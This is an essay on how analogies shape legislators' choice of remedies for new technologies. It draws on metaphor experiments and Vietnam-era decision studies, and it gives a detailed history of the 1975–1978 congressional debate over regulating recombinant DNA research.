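# How legislators chose analogies for new technologies and what the analogies made them do

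## How comparisons enter lawmaking

Legislators often decide how to treat a new technology by comparing it with something the law already covers. American legislators and their witnesses have compared the internet to newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies; social media to tobacco; cryptocurrency to company shares, farm commodities and gambling; and artificial intelligence to medicines and nuclear reactors. The comparison matters because it brings to mind the rules that already apply to the familiar thing. Someone who thinks of a reactor will think of an operating licence and government inspectors, while someone who thinks of a newspaper will think of a free press and, at worst, a libel suit after publication.

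An analogy compares a new technology with something familiar, and people use the comparison to decide how to treat the technology. The term overlaps with "metaphor". Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, defines the two separately in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the comparisons people make for AI, but then uses them more or less interchangeably because the mind seems to process both in similar ways. This matters here because most of the experiments on the subject concern metaphors.

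A reference class is the set of earlier things that people group a new technology with when they predict its effects or choose rules for it. People who group social media with comic books and television, which alarmed earlier generations of parents, will expect the alarm to fade, while those who group it with habit-forming products will expect a long fight over sales to minors.

A remedy is what a law does about a problem. It may demand a licence, a test or a label, impose liability, set an age limit, ban the thing outright, grant immunity from lawsuits, or do nothing. A legal category is a class that the law already defines, such as publisher or drug, and that carries a fixed set of duties and remedies. An analogy has most force when it leads to a legal category, because the remedies then arrive as a set. These are the main categories as American law has traditionally drawn them:

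| Category | Duties | When something goes wrong | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | None before publication | Liability for what it prints | Courts |
| Distributor (a bookshop) | None before sale | Liability only if it knew or should have known of the unlawful content | Courts |
| Common carrier (a telephone company) | Service to all comers on equal terms | Penalties for unfair terms; usually no liability for what it carries | Federal Communications Commission |
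| Licensed facility (a nuclear plant) | A licence before operation, then inspections | Fines, suspension or loss of the licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Drug | Proof of safety and effectiveness before sale; an approved label | Withdrawal from the market; lawsuits | Food and Drug Administration |
| Consumer product | Safety standards, mostly without prior approval | Recalls, bans, lawsuits over defects | Consumer Product Safety Commission; courts |
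| Security (a company share) | Registration and disclosure to investors, unless an exemption applies | Penalties; refunds to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Commodity (wheat, gold) | Few for plain cash sales; registration for exchanges and brokers dealing in futures, which are contracts to trade later at a price fixed now | Penalties for fraud and manipulation | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |

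The largest difference is timing. A drug maker needs an official's approval before the first sale, whereas a publisher can publish without approval and be held liable afterward. The gaps in each row also matter. Drug law does not require a company to serve every customer, and common carrier law has no test for whether a service harms its users. A witness who wants Congress to treat a new service like a telephone company is therefore proposing rules without a safety test, perhaps without realizing it.

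Social media firms have resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies". Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI treats such terms as a legal "sorter" that puts a business into one regulatory category or another. AI chatbots pose the same problem under Section 230, the 1996 American provision under which online services do not count as the publisher of what others post. A court would probably leave a chatbot's maker immune if it likened the chatbot to a search engine, but would hold the maker liable if it saw the chatbot as an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the material. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* suggests that many AI products might not survive being classed as information content providers.

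Judges deciding a case about a new technology mostly have to choose among existing legal categories. A legislature can borrow licensing from nuclear law without the inspectors, or create a new category. So when legislators adopt a familiar set of rules whole, their choice needs explaining.

### From a witness to an agency

Comparisons shape policy well before anyone writes a bill. The Institute for Law & AI review distinguishes five stages. First, during invention, comparisons attract or repel engineers and investors. The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric vehicles after General Motors abruptly cancelled its EV1. Second, they influence which academic fields study a technology's effects, and with what tools. Third, they help to set the regulatory agenda by making officials care about a problem or ignore it. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel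 mines gained from a focus on gruesome injuries, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". Fourth, they direct the policy debate towards particular problems and policy tools, as when people compared nanotechnology to asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Fifth, they influence how legislatures and courts respond.

Comparisons usually enter Congress through a witness, a staff memo or an existing statute. The committee majority's staff choose most of the witnesses, which gives them considerable control over which comparisons members hear. Witnesses file written statements before the hearing, and staff circulate a briefing memo, often with suggested questions. If the memo contains a comparison, several members may repeat it at the same hearing, and a reader of the transcript could easily mistake one staff member's idea for a spontaneous consensus.

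At a hearing, a member asks whether the new technology is like an older one, and the witness accepts the comparison, amends it or offers another. The exchange puts the comparison on the public record, where reporters and other members can find it and reuse it.

Each chamber of Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn a member's wishes into statutory language. They need a definition, a duty, an agency and a penalty, and an existing act can supply all four. The lawyers can stretch the old act's definition to cover the new technology or copy its structure into a new act. Drafting turns the comparison into a rule, and sometimes the old term stays in the text, as "publisher" does in Section 230.

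After a law is enacted, agency officials apply the comparison using methods they already know. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration are used to asking for trials, and officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission are used to asking for disclosure documents. An agency can also interpret an old statute to cover a new technology without a new bill, and the companies concerned can then sue. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves whether the old category fits.

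Committee jurisdiction affects which comparisons legislators favour. In the Senate a bill goes to the committee whose subject predominates in it. In the House the Speaker refers it, sometimes to several committees. The agriculture committees in both chambers oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, because futures trading grew up around grain, while the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee oversee the Securities and Exchange Commission. A digital token therefore falls to the agriculture committees if it is treated like wheat, and to the other two if it is treated like a share. Members of each committee have a reason, apart from the merits, to prefer the comparison that gives them influence. The judiciary committees, which handle courts and civil liability, can more easily write a bill that allows lawsuits than one that requires licences. Some comparisons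 probably go nowhere because none of the members considering them has the power to act on them.

### What analogies do for people who decide

The fullest account of analogies in government comes from the study of war. In *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain the American intervention in Vietnam. He argued that leaders use analogies to process information as well as to defend their policies in public. In his account, an analogy helps leaders define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action. It also helps them evaluate that course by suggesting whether it will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

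The Korean War shows how the tasks fit together. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea believed that a northern state had attacked a southern one, so the war was aggression and not merely a civil war, and that the stakes reached beyond Vietnam. They also believed that sending American troops was the proper response, that the troops would probably prevail as they had in Korea, and that resisting an invader was just. But too heavy an attack on the North might bring in China, as it had in 1950. In Khong's account, that risk helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson's government chose gradual escalation over withdrawal or a far heavier bombing campaign. The analogy therefore accounts for the form of the decision, which general hostility to communism would not. Two other comparisons competed with it. Munich, the 1938 settlement with Hitler, made the stakes seem higher, while doubters based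 their case on Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

Lawmakers ask much the same questions about a new technology, and the same standard of proof applies. To show that an analogy shaped a law, one has to show that it explains why legislators chose a particular measure, such as a licence instead of a label, and not only that they wanted to act.

Khong also found that policymakers often use analogies badly. Two Harvard teachers, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, had already proposed a method for using them more carefully in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes their "mini-methods", which are meant to slow the rush to action and keep officials from treating early assumptions and analogies as answers. Officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. For each analogy, they then list the similarities between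 the old case and the present one in one column and the differences in another.

A chatbot resembles a medicine in that its maker knows far more than the buyer and harm may appear only after long use. But a pill keeps the same composition after approval, while a company may update its chatbot every few weeks. A pill also has a stated purpose against which a trial can measure it. These differences matter to the choice of remedy because approval before sale presumes a fixed product with a known use. The fact that people swallow pills and only type to chatbots may be more striking, but it matters much less to that choice. Listing likenesses and differences doesn't show which differences are important, though it does force whoever makes the comparison to consider the differences.

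### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Khong's historical evidence leaves room for doubt about what people were thinking. Psychologists have tried to measure the effect directly. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, more jails) and social reform (schools, the economy, a search for root causes).

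Most students in both groups proposed enforcement, but the share was 74 per cent among those who read crime described as a beast and 56 per cent among those who read it described as a virus. Only 15 of the 485 students said the metaphor had influenced their answer. Most credited the statistics, which were the same for everyone. In a second experiment, with 253 people recruited online, the two versions differed by a single word, and 71 per cent of the beast group proposed enforcement, against 54 per cent of the virus group.

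The effect vanished when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word (64 per cent against 65), so the word had to describe crime to make a difference. When the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, it had no effect on which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people take in whatever follows. If that holds for legislators, a comparison in the chair's opening statement at a hearing should have more effect than the same comparison at the end of the day. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that, in later experiments, the effect persisted when people chose a policy from a list instead of thinking of one themselves.

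Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers later failed to find this effect in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and a version without phrases, such as weakened "defense systems", that might reinforce the beast or virus metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. They scored each person from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the averages were nearly the same, at 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral wording. Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement, whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans in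 the second experiment.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who had run the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Their main point concerned one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes. People in their earlier survey had rated it as leaning towards enforcement (59 on a scale of 100), but by 2014 a new sample rated it as leaning towards reform (37). Steen and colleagues had used the old coding. With the new coding, the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, pooled with a fresh sample, did show an effect, with 34.0 per cent of people who read the beast version choosing enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of those who read the virus version.

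This defence is a little weak, because the pooled effect came mainly from the item whose meaning was in dispute. Under the old coding, the same pooled data showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with people who read about a virus more inclined to enforcement. A further experiment provides better evidence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky removed the disputed item and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read about a virus. In the same experiment, 70.7 per cent of Republicans and 48.8 per cent of Democrats chose patrols. The 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the gap between the parties, but by 2015 the party gap was nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

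Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the expected difference only after excluding answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. With those answers included, as in the original procedure, the difference was not statistically significant.

Taken together, the studies suggest that a metaphor can shift opinion by a few percentage points, and that the shift of 17 or 18 points in the first experiments was probably an overestimate. The experiments also took place under conditions very different from lawmaking. The participants were students and online workers who read one paragraph, alone, about Addison, a city they had no stake in, though an experiment on metaphors for net neutrality comes closer to a real legislative dispute. Legislators hear rival comparisons from people with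 an interest in the outcome, and they have to consider their parties, staff and voters. However, a comparison with a drug or a security has existing statutes behind it, unlike a word such as "beast", and an experiment of this kind would not detect any influence the comparison has through drafting and jurisdiction.

### Reasoning or justification

Many scholars suspect that the decision usually comes before the analogy. Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the start of the War on Terror, leaders have increasingly chosen analogies for their ideological usefulness. He also cites the Suez crisis of 1956, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to win American support for military action by writing to President Eisenhower that Nasser's seizure of the canal resembled Hitler's early moves. The comparison need not have shaped Eden's own decision.

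Even when legislators sincerely believe in an analogy, their choice may have little to do with how well it fits the technology. Mumford cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that politicians favour comparisons from their own experience, the events that marked their generation and the last war. For legislators, the last major hearing may have a similar influence.

Public transcripts make it harder to tell whether an analogy shaped a decision or only justified it. Khong could use documents that officials had not written for an audience, but people at a hearing are speaking to one, so the congressional record will always make analogies look more like justifications than they were. Still, transcripts and dated bills contain some evidence that can separate the two.

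Judging whether a comparison influenced a bill starts with the order of events. If a senator introduced a licensing bill in March and began comparing the technology to reactors in May, the comparison did not produce the bill. The case for influence is much stronger if the comparison came earlier and the bill then took on features of the law governing reactors that no previous draft had contained.

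Who introduced a comparison also matters. One that comes from a trade association and leads to exactly the remedy its members want deserves more suspicion than one a legislator adopts from an opponent's witness even though it weakens the legislator's own position.

The best evidence that a comparison shaped a bill is that the remedy changed when the comparison did. If a member calls a company a publisher one year and a common carrier the next but supports the same bill throughout, the comparison isn't shaping the member's position. If a bill loses its licensing requirement when legislators stop comparing the technology to a nuclear reactor, the comparison may have been the reason for the requirement. But an election or a lobbying campaign could have removed both, and where interests, party or committee power account for the remedy equally well, they are the better explanation. An analogy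 and political interests can also both matter, since a senator may choose an analogy cynically and still persuade a colleague who takes it seriously.

For any technology that reaches a legislature, then, there are five questions to ask:

1. What did legislators and witnesses compare the technology to?
2. Who supplied the comparison?
3. Which remedies did it bring in, and which did it leave out?
4. What became law?
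5. Did anyone later revise the comparison?

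## Recombinant DNA research in Congress, 1975 to 1978

Before members of Congress began looking for comparisons to gene splicing, biologists were already treating the bacteria they altered as possible germs, and had taken their safety rules from laboratories that handled actual germs. Over the next three years, members and witnesses compared gene splicing to many other things, from the splitting of the atom to Galileo's heresy. Almost every bill would have enforced the biologists' rules, but none became law.

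DNA is the molecule that carries hereditary information, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually tells a cell how to make one protein. By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at specific points. In a briefing for lay readers, Bartenstein (1977) described how Stanley Cohen and Annie Chang at Stanford used them to join a foreign fragment to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria sometimes pass to one another. They put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the bacterium copied the foreign gene every time it divided. Cohen and Chang began with genes from other bacteria and went on to genes from a toad. The method could provide unlimited copies of any gene for study and, eventually, bacteria that made useful proteins such as insulin. But nobody knew how a bacterium that lives in people would behave with a gene its species had never carried.

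### The scientists' pause and the Guidelines

Biologists discussed the danger of recombinant DNA research at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973 and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off the experiments that looked riskiest. These would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or added DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Biologists complied, though no law required it.

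In February 1975 an international group met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could start again. They ranked experiments by possible danger and set precautions for each rank. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed rooms, and others were biological. Time's *Doomsday*, for example, describes plans for mutant strains of *E. coli* that would die almost instantly outside the test tube. The group still ruled out some experiments altogether.

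The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of medical research, turned these recommendations into its Guidelines of 23 June 1976. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed suite like those used for the deadliest viruses. For riskier DNA, researchers had to use stricter physical containment, a weaker bacterium or both. The Guidelines also banned certain experiments and any release of the altered organisms into the environment. A researcher who broke them could lose NIH funding. Maxine Singer of the National Cancer Institute, who had co-chaired the 1973 conference, called that threat "a powerful sanction" in her statement for the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

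The comparison to germs had already led to a remedy before any bill existed. If the danger is that a microbe might escape, the sensible response is to contain it, and the work can continue as long as the containment is good enough. The comparison gives no reason to ask who should own the microbe or whether anyone should make it.

Critics of the Guidelines made analogies about the rule-makers rather than the bacteria. One said that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". David Hogness of Stanford, who inserted random pieces of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, headed the NIH subcommittee that drafted the rules. Jonathan King of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Time that this was like having "the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts". Unlike the germ comparison, King's implies that the remedy is an independent regulator, and it mattered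 more to the Senate than anything said about the atom.

### Four existing laws

The Guidelines bound NIH's grantees, and other federal agencies that paid for such research adopted them, but a drug company spending its own money could ignore them. In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), whose department included NIH, to close the gap. They relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the secretary make rules to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states or entering the country.

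The petitioners took the germ comparison literally. *E. coli* already infects people and swaps genes with relatives such as *Salmonella*, so they argued that a small change might produce a strain that spreads illness. The department's own regulations defined a communicable disease as an illness due to an infectious agent or its toxic product, and the department used section 361 to control how laboratories shipped such agents. The petitioners argued that the risk of disease justified rules for experiments as well as shipments. They asked the secretary to make the Guidelines binding on everyone at once, and then to hold hearings on whether the research should proceed and under what conditions. Burke Zimmerman, a scientist on the Environmental Defense Fund's staff, signed the covering letter. He later joined the staff of the House health subcommittee, where he argued for a quite different solution.

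A committee of federal agencies was studying the same gap. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, chaired it, and he reported its conclusions to Representative Paul Rogers's health subcommittee on 17 March 1977. The transcript, in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), shows that the agencies' lawyers had singled out four laws for detailed study. Each law would have put gene splicing into a different reference class, with its own remedies and its own blind spot:

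| Law | What gene splicing would have counted as | Remedy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | A hazard at work | Workplace standards, inspections, fines | State university staff in many states; the public outside the building |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | A chemical | Notice before manufacture, testing, restrictions | Small quantities made for research |
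| Hazardous Materials Transportation Act (1975) | Dangerous cargo | Rules on packing, labelling, handling and routes | Anything that stayed in the laboratory |
| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | A communicable disease | Inspection, disinfection and other measures the secretary thought necessary | Organisms that harmed crops or wildlife but not people |

The lawyers found that the four laws could impose some requirements on much of the research. But even together the laws did not clearly cover all of it, and opponents of a broad reading would probably sue. A presidential order would not help, since it could not bind researchers who took no federal money.

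Section 361 came closest, and officials went back to it in late 1977. By then the politics had reversed, and some scientists who opposed the new bills had begun to favour section 361 because it would extend the Guidelines without creating a new bureaucracy. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for the House subcommittee in early 1978, Zimmerman reported the administration's answer, which was that the section "would work legally" but many people thought it a bad precedent that might lead to the regulation of other activities. Officials therefore turned down the legal category that fitted best because they might later have to put other activities in it. This is hard to reconcile with a simple picture in which a comparison leads people to a category and they then apply its remedies.

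### Fredrickson before the House

Fredrickson told Rogers that Congress needed to pass a new law and that HEW should administer it. He pointed to the department's experience with infectious agents at the Center for Disease Control and with biological products at the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison to disease thus still influenced the choice of department, even though he proposed a new law instead of using the disease statute.

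Fredrickson's committee proposed licensing each facility and registering each project. The licence would make a laboratory responsible for its people and their work, and the government would know who was doing what. Fredrickson opposed prior approval of individual experiments because researchers changed their procedures too often for an agency to keep up. The law would cover the "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so nobody would have to decide where research ended and manufacture began. The HEW secretary could exempt experiments that later proved harmless. A single national standard would override state and local rules, though a state that passed identical rules could help to enforce them. When HEW Secretary Joseph Califano released the plan the day before, he conceded that it would mean "an unusual regulation of activities affecting basic science".

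Members criticized the plan on several grounds. Representative Andrew Maguire of New Jersey asked why anyone needed an exemption from something as simple as registering. He also objected that the committee's report seemed to apologize for punishing anybody when it described revoking a licence as a very punitive step. Fredrickson answered that one investigator's breach could shut down a whole institution. This is a weakness of licensing buildings, because officials will hesitate to impose such a large penalty. Senators who considered licences for AI developers in 2023 faced the same choice about what a licence should cover.

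Tim Lee Carter, a physician and Republican from Kentucky, asked about cloned frogs, cloned humans and whether the country should expect an "alpha, beta, delta, gamma man", a reference to the castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Fredrickson said that confusing recombinant DNA with "so-called genetic engineering" was a "dangerous distortion". Carter's comparison led to no proposal. His practical questions, about whether to license researchers and approve projects, treated the research as a matter of laboratory safety.

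Richard Ottinger of New York thought Congress had perhaps faced no graver question of public safety "ever since we had to deal with the splitting of the atom". He was considering a moratorium while scientists from different countries sought agreement, and he pressed Fredrickson for the odds that a harmful strain would emerge. Fredrickson guessed one in a million. He added that the Guidelines were deliberately "in a sense, an overkill" in case he was wrong.

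Ottinger and Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had already introduced matching bills that would have required licences, regulated patents and made researchers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Ottinger reasoned that private groups would then take more care. Fredrickson's committee wanted to leave damages to state law. It feared that institutions would be unable to buy insurance and might have to stop the research unless Congress indemnified them. Congress had done something similar for nuclear reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited operators' liability and put federal money behind private insurance. Fredrickson didn't mention this precedent in his answer. It might have rescued strict liability, but the member who brought up atomic energy did so to raise alarm, not to suggest a similar scheme.

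Three weeks later, in his *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977) to a Senate subcommittee, Fredrickson compared the new rules with the review boards that NIH already required for experiments on people and animals. He said biomedical research was moving from a long period of relative privacy to one of public scrutiny. The comparison made regulation look like the next step in a familiar process. It also favoured local committees inside research institutions, which the Guidelines already used.

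Members' comparisons followed committee jurisdiction at least as closely as they followed the biology. The health subcommittee dealt with hazards to the public, so its members talked about catastrophe and licences. The House science subcommittee, under Ray Thornton of Arkansas, dealt with science policy. Thornton opened its twelve days of hearings with the strains that discovery puts on society, recalling that Galileo's contemporaries had thought him guilty of both scientific error and heresy.

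### Kennedy's commission

Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on 1 April 1977. It followed Fredrickson's plan, putting HEW in charge and requiring facilities to be licensed and projects to be registered. The NIH Guidelines would serve as interim standards, with whatever changes the secretary thought necessary. HEW's patent counsel, Norman Latker, sent universities the bill and Kennedy's speech with a covering note, *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. In the speech, Kennedy said the administration had left several questions open, including whether HEW should contain a commission with most of its members from outside biomedical research.

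By July Kennedy's committee had gone further and proposed a free-standing national commission that would set standards and license laboratories, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* in the Chronicle of Higher Education. Six of its 11 members would be non-biologists. The Senate report put the cost at $3.6 million in the first year, including 50 inspectors.

Kennedy's speech never mentions nuclear regulation, although a commission that licenses dangerous facilities resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created only in 1974, after deciding that one agency shouldn't both promote and police nuclear power. The Senate report's reasoning was similar, but its argument, as Fields gives it, concerned NIH's conflict of interest. The report held that HEW was the wrong regulator because NIH, which was part of HEW, financed much of the research. Singer had already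 argued, without mentioning reactors, that a principal sponsor of research was not the right agency to enforce rules on everyone else.

The proposed DNA commission may have been modelled partly on the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress had set up that body in 1974, after revelations of abuse in medical experiments, with 11 members, of whom no more than five could be researchers. The DNA commission would also have had 11 members, six of them non-biologists, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members. In his April speech, Kennedy proposed that part of the human-subjects commission should study the ethics of gene splicing. That commission only gave advice, so it cannot explain the licences or the inspectors. No one in this record based the DNA commission on nuclear regulation. On this evidence, its membership probably came from medical ethics,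 its purpose from NIH's conflict of interest, and its licences from Fredrickson's committee.

Rogers's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), was introduced on 20 June. It amended the Public Health Service Act and kept HEW in charge. Its co-sponsors included Ottinger, who had talked of the atom, Maguire, who had worried about loopholes, and Carter, who had asked about Huxley. Their comparisons had differed much more than the remedies they would accept.

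### The review in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, settled its own dispute over recombinant DNA research while Congress was still holding hearings. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, in an old building infested with pharaoh ants that exterminators could not get rid of. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and the city council objected. Yanow (1996), in *Ecologies of Technological Metaphors and the Theme of Control*, reconstructed the quarrel from press reports and official documents. According to Yanow, the public pictured Frankenstein's monster escaping from the laboratory, and the ants made an escape easy to imagine. Harvard made things worse by asking the city manager for a building permit two days after the council had postponed its vote, and Vellucci complained that Harvard had walked out in the middle of the dance.

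By then the city manager had already appointed a review board of ordinary citizens, reasoning that scientists might have a stake in the result. The members studied the biology and reported that the research could go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with some additional safeguards. In February 1977 the council wrote that advice into an ordinance covering all such research in the city, whoever paid for it. Congress was trying and failing to get the same coverage nationally. Singer, a defender of the research, said the board's report should quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle complex technical issues.

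Yanow argues that the debate moved from the benefits and dangers of the work to a contest between the scientist's right to academic freedom and the public's right to protection from harm. That describes the quarrel well but explains the outcome less well, because a town afraid of Frankenstein's monster might have been expected to ban the research. Cambridge instead adopted the biologists' own rules and added a few. The frightening comparison got the subject onto the council's agenda and gave citizens a say, but the remedy came from the Guidelines.

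### Why Congress passed nothing

Cambridge also changed the politics in Washington. Fields reports that many researchers urged Congress that spring to set uniform national rules because towns with universities had begun to write their own. Scientists wanted a federal law mainly as protection from city councils, so their support depended on preemption, the power of a national law to displace state and local laws on the same subject.

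Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist, led a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups that disliked much of Kennedy's Senate bill. The coalition wanted HEW to hold the authority and local biohazard committees, on which researchers had a substantial voice, to do much of the supervision. Halvorson said the Senate bill gave too much control to lay people and would build an expensive bureaucracy. The House subcommittee's bill met most of the coalition's principles. Opponents also appealed to scientific freedom. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told senators that November that the First Amendment protected research. Fredrickson had already publicly given up that argument.

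The evidence on risk changed at the same time. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, couldn't colonize a normal human gut and that a bit of foreign DNA was very unlikely to change that. In September 1977 Cohen announced that similar recombination occurred in nature, and Yanow reports that many scientists who had opposed the research changed their minds. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were advancing just as some of the people who had first warned of the dangers became convinced the work could be safe.

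Biologists at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the copies and started again. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned them about it in November 1977. The episode weakened the claim that scientists could regulate themselves, and it probably kept legislation under consideration for a few more months. In December Fredrickson and congressional staff met to design a smaller bill.

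According to Zimmerman's memo, the resulting bill would bind everyone, public or private, to the containment and experimental sections of the Guidelines for two years. Violators would face the loss of HEW grants, a $5,000 civil penalty or an injunction. The bill dropped the regulatory commission and the elaborate administrative detail of the 1977 bills, though it provided HEW with inspectors. A separate commission, with no power to regulate, would study federal policy and the long-term uses of all genetic manipulation. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed".

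The draft still ran into a dispute over preemption. It let a city or state keep a stricter rule only if the rule was necessary to protect health or the environment. Zimmerman predicted that this clause would cause the fiercest debate, with university administrations lobbying for strong preemption and environmental groups against it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard dropped its support when an amendment weakened the federal override. Harley Staggers, chairman of the House commerce committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Staff members found errors in the lobbyist's procedural language, and Rogers persuaded Staggers to accept another version that restored the strong override.

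The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce approved the bill in March 1978. *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* reports that participants argued over whether Staggers had forced the preemption clause through, and that one observer thought he had enough proxy votes to win a roll call anyway. Kennedy's new Senate version had no such clause, and the Senate was waiting to see what the House did. The committee's *Recombinant DNA act* (1978) went to the full House on 24 March with dissenting and separate views attached. Thornton's subcommittee held a hearing on 11 April. Neither chamber passed a bill before the Congress ended.

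The germ comparison did not help decide whether federal rules should preempt local ones, because it supported both sides. Fredrickson argued that an infection could cross any border and so needed one national standard. A Cambridge resident could argue that the people living next to the laboratory would catch it first and so should have the final say. People took positions based on their interests instead, so a university that had just fought its city council wanted the federal government to overrule city councils.

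Zimmerman also attributed the failure of the 1977 bills to members of Congress who agreed on the substance but submitted so many amendments on minor procedural points that the bills lost momentum. He wrote that the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had never disagreed that the Guidelines would be the safety standards. He was promoting a compromise, so he had a motive to describe the quarrel as a misunderstanding, and he overstated the agreement. Ottinger told Fredrickson that the Guidelines might not protect people enough, and reminded him that two MIT scientists had told the subcommittee the work should not go forward at all. Zimmerman's former employer had asked for hearings on whether to allow it. But the bills support his account. Even Ottinger, the Guidelines' sharpest critic on the panel, later co-sponsored a bill that would have enforced them.

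The timing of the changes in remedies also suggests that the analogies did not decide them. The House proposal dropped facility licences between the spring of 1977 and early 1978, although its sponsors still treated the organisms as possible germs. Over that period, estimates of how dangerous the germs were changed, as did the strength of the scientists' lobby and everyone's patience with detailed drafting. Talk of the atom was not followed by any distinctively nuclear provision. The germ comparison did shape the outcome, but at Asilomar and NIH, where biologists made containment the standard before most members of Congress had heard of a plasmid. Congress spent two years arguing over who should enforce that standard.

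NIH then revised the standard without Congress. *Federal Regulation of Recombinant DNA Technology* (Naumann, 1986) describes how the 1976 Guidelines presumed that all recombinant work was dangerous because nobody could properly assess the risk. The 1978 revision replaced that presumption with a long list of exempt organisms that had well-known traits and a long laboratory history. The comparison with germs then covered only unfamiliar or harmful spliced organisms. Companies without NIH money could still legally ignore the rules, although many chose to follow them.

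### What the containment frame left out

Ownership was already an issue when the Guidelines came out. In June 1976 Stanford and the University of California asked NIH to review its policy on patents for recombinant DNA inventions made with federal grants. The department's usual agreements gave a university first claim to such inventions. Fredrickson's committee was still studying the matter when he testified. The rules on physical containment and weakened bacteria didn't address whether the public should share in inventions it had paid for.

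Commercial secrecy was a related problem. Registration would require companies and universities to describe their plans to the government, and Latker warned that S. 1217 did not specially protect that information. Fredrickson's committee wanted to protect trade secrets unless public safety required disclosure, and Ottinger objected that the public would see little. Carter asked about an oil-eating bacterium, which Fredrickson attributed to General Electric. The company's claim to own that organism reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1980 that a living, human-made microorganism could be patented. The Court settled the question under existing patent law, and none of the safety bills had tried to settle it.

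Military use came up briefly. The Defense Department had told Fredrickson's committee that national security might require exemptions from the Guidelines. The committee decided it had no mandate to judge this, and Fredrickson thought the authority to do so should rest at Cabinet level or higher.

The most deliberate omission was the application of the technique to people. Singer acknowledged that scientists had posed the issue as "a problem in the safety of living things", and that some critics found this too narrow. She replied that the moral questions deserved broader discussion, and that scientists could take responsibility for applying knowledge only after they had it. Her reply had some merit, since nobody in 1977 could say which human uses would prove possible. But Stanford and the University of California had asked about patents nine months before she spoke, so people were already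 pursuing at least some applications before the knowledge was complete.

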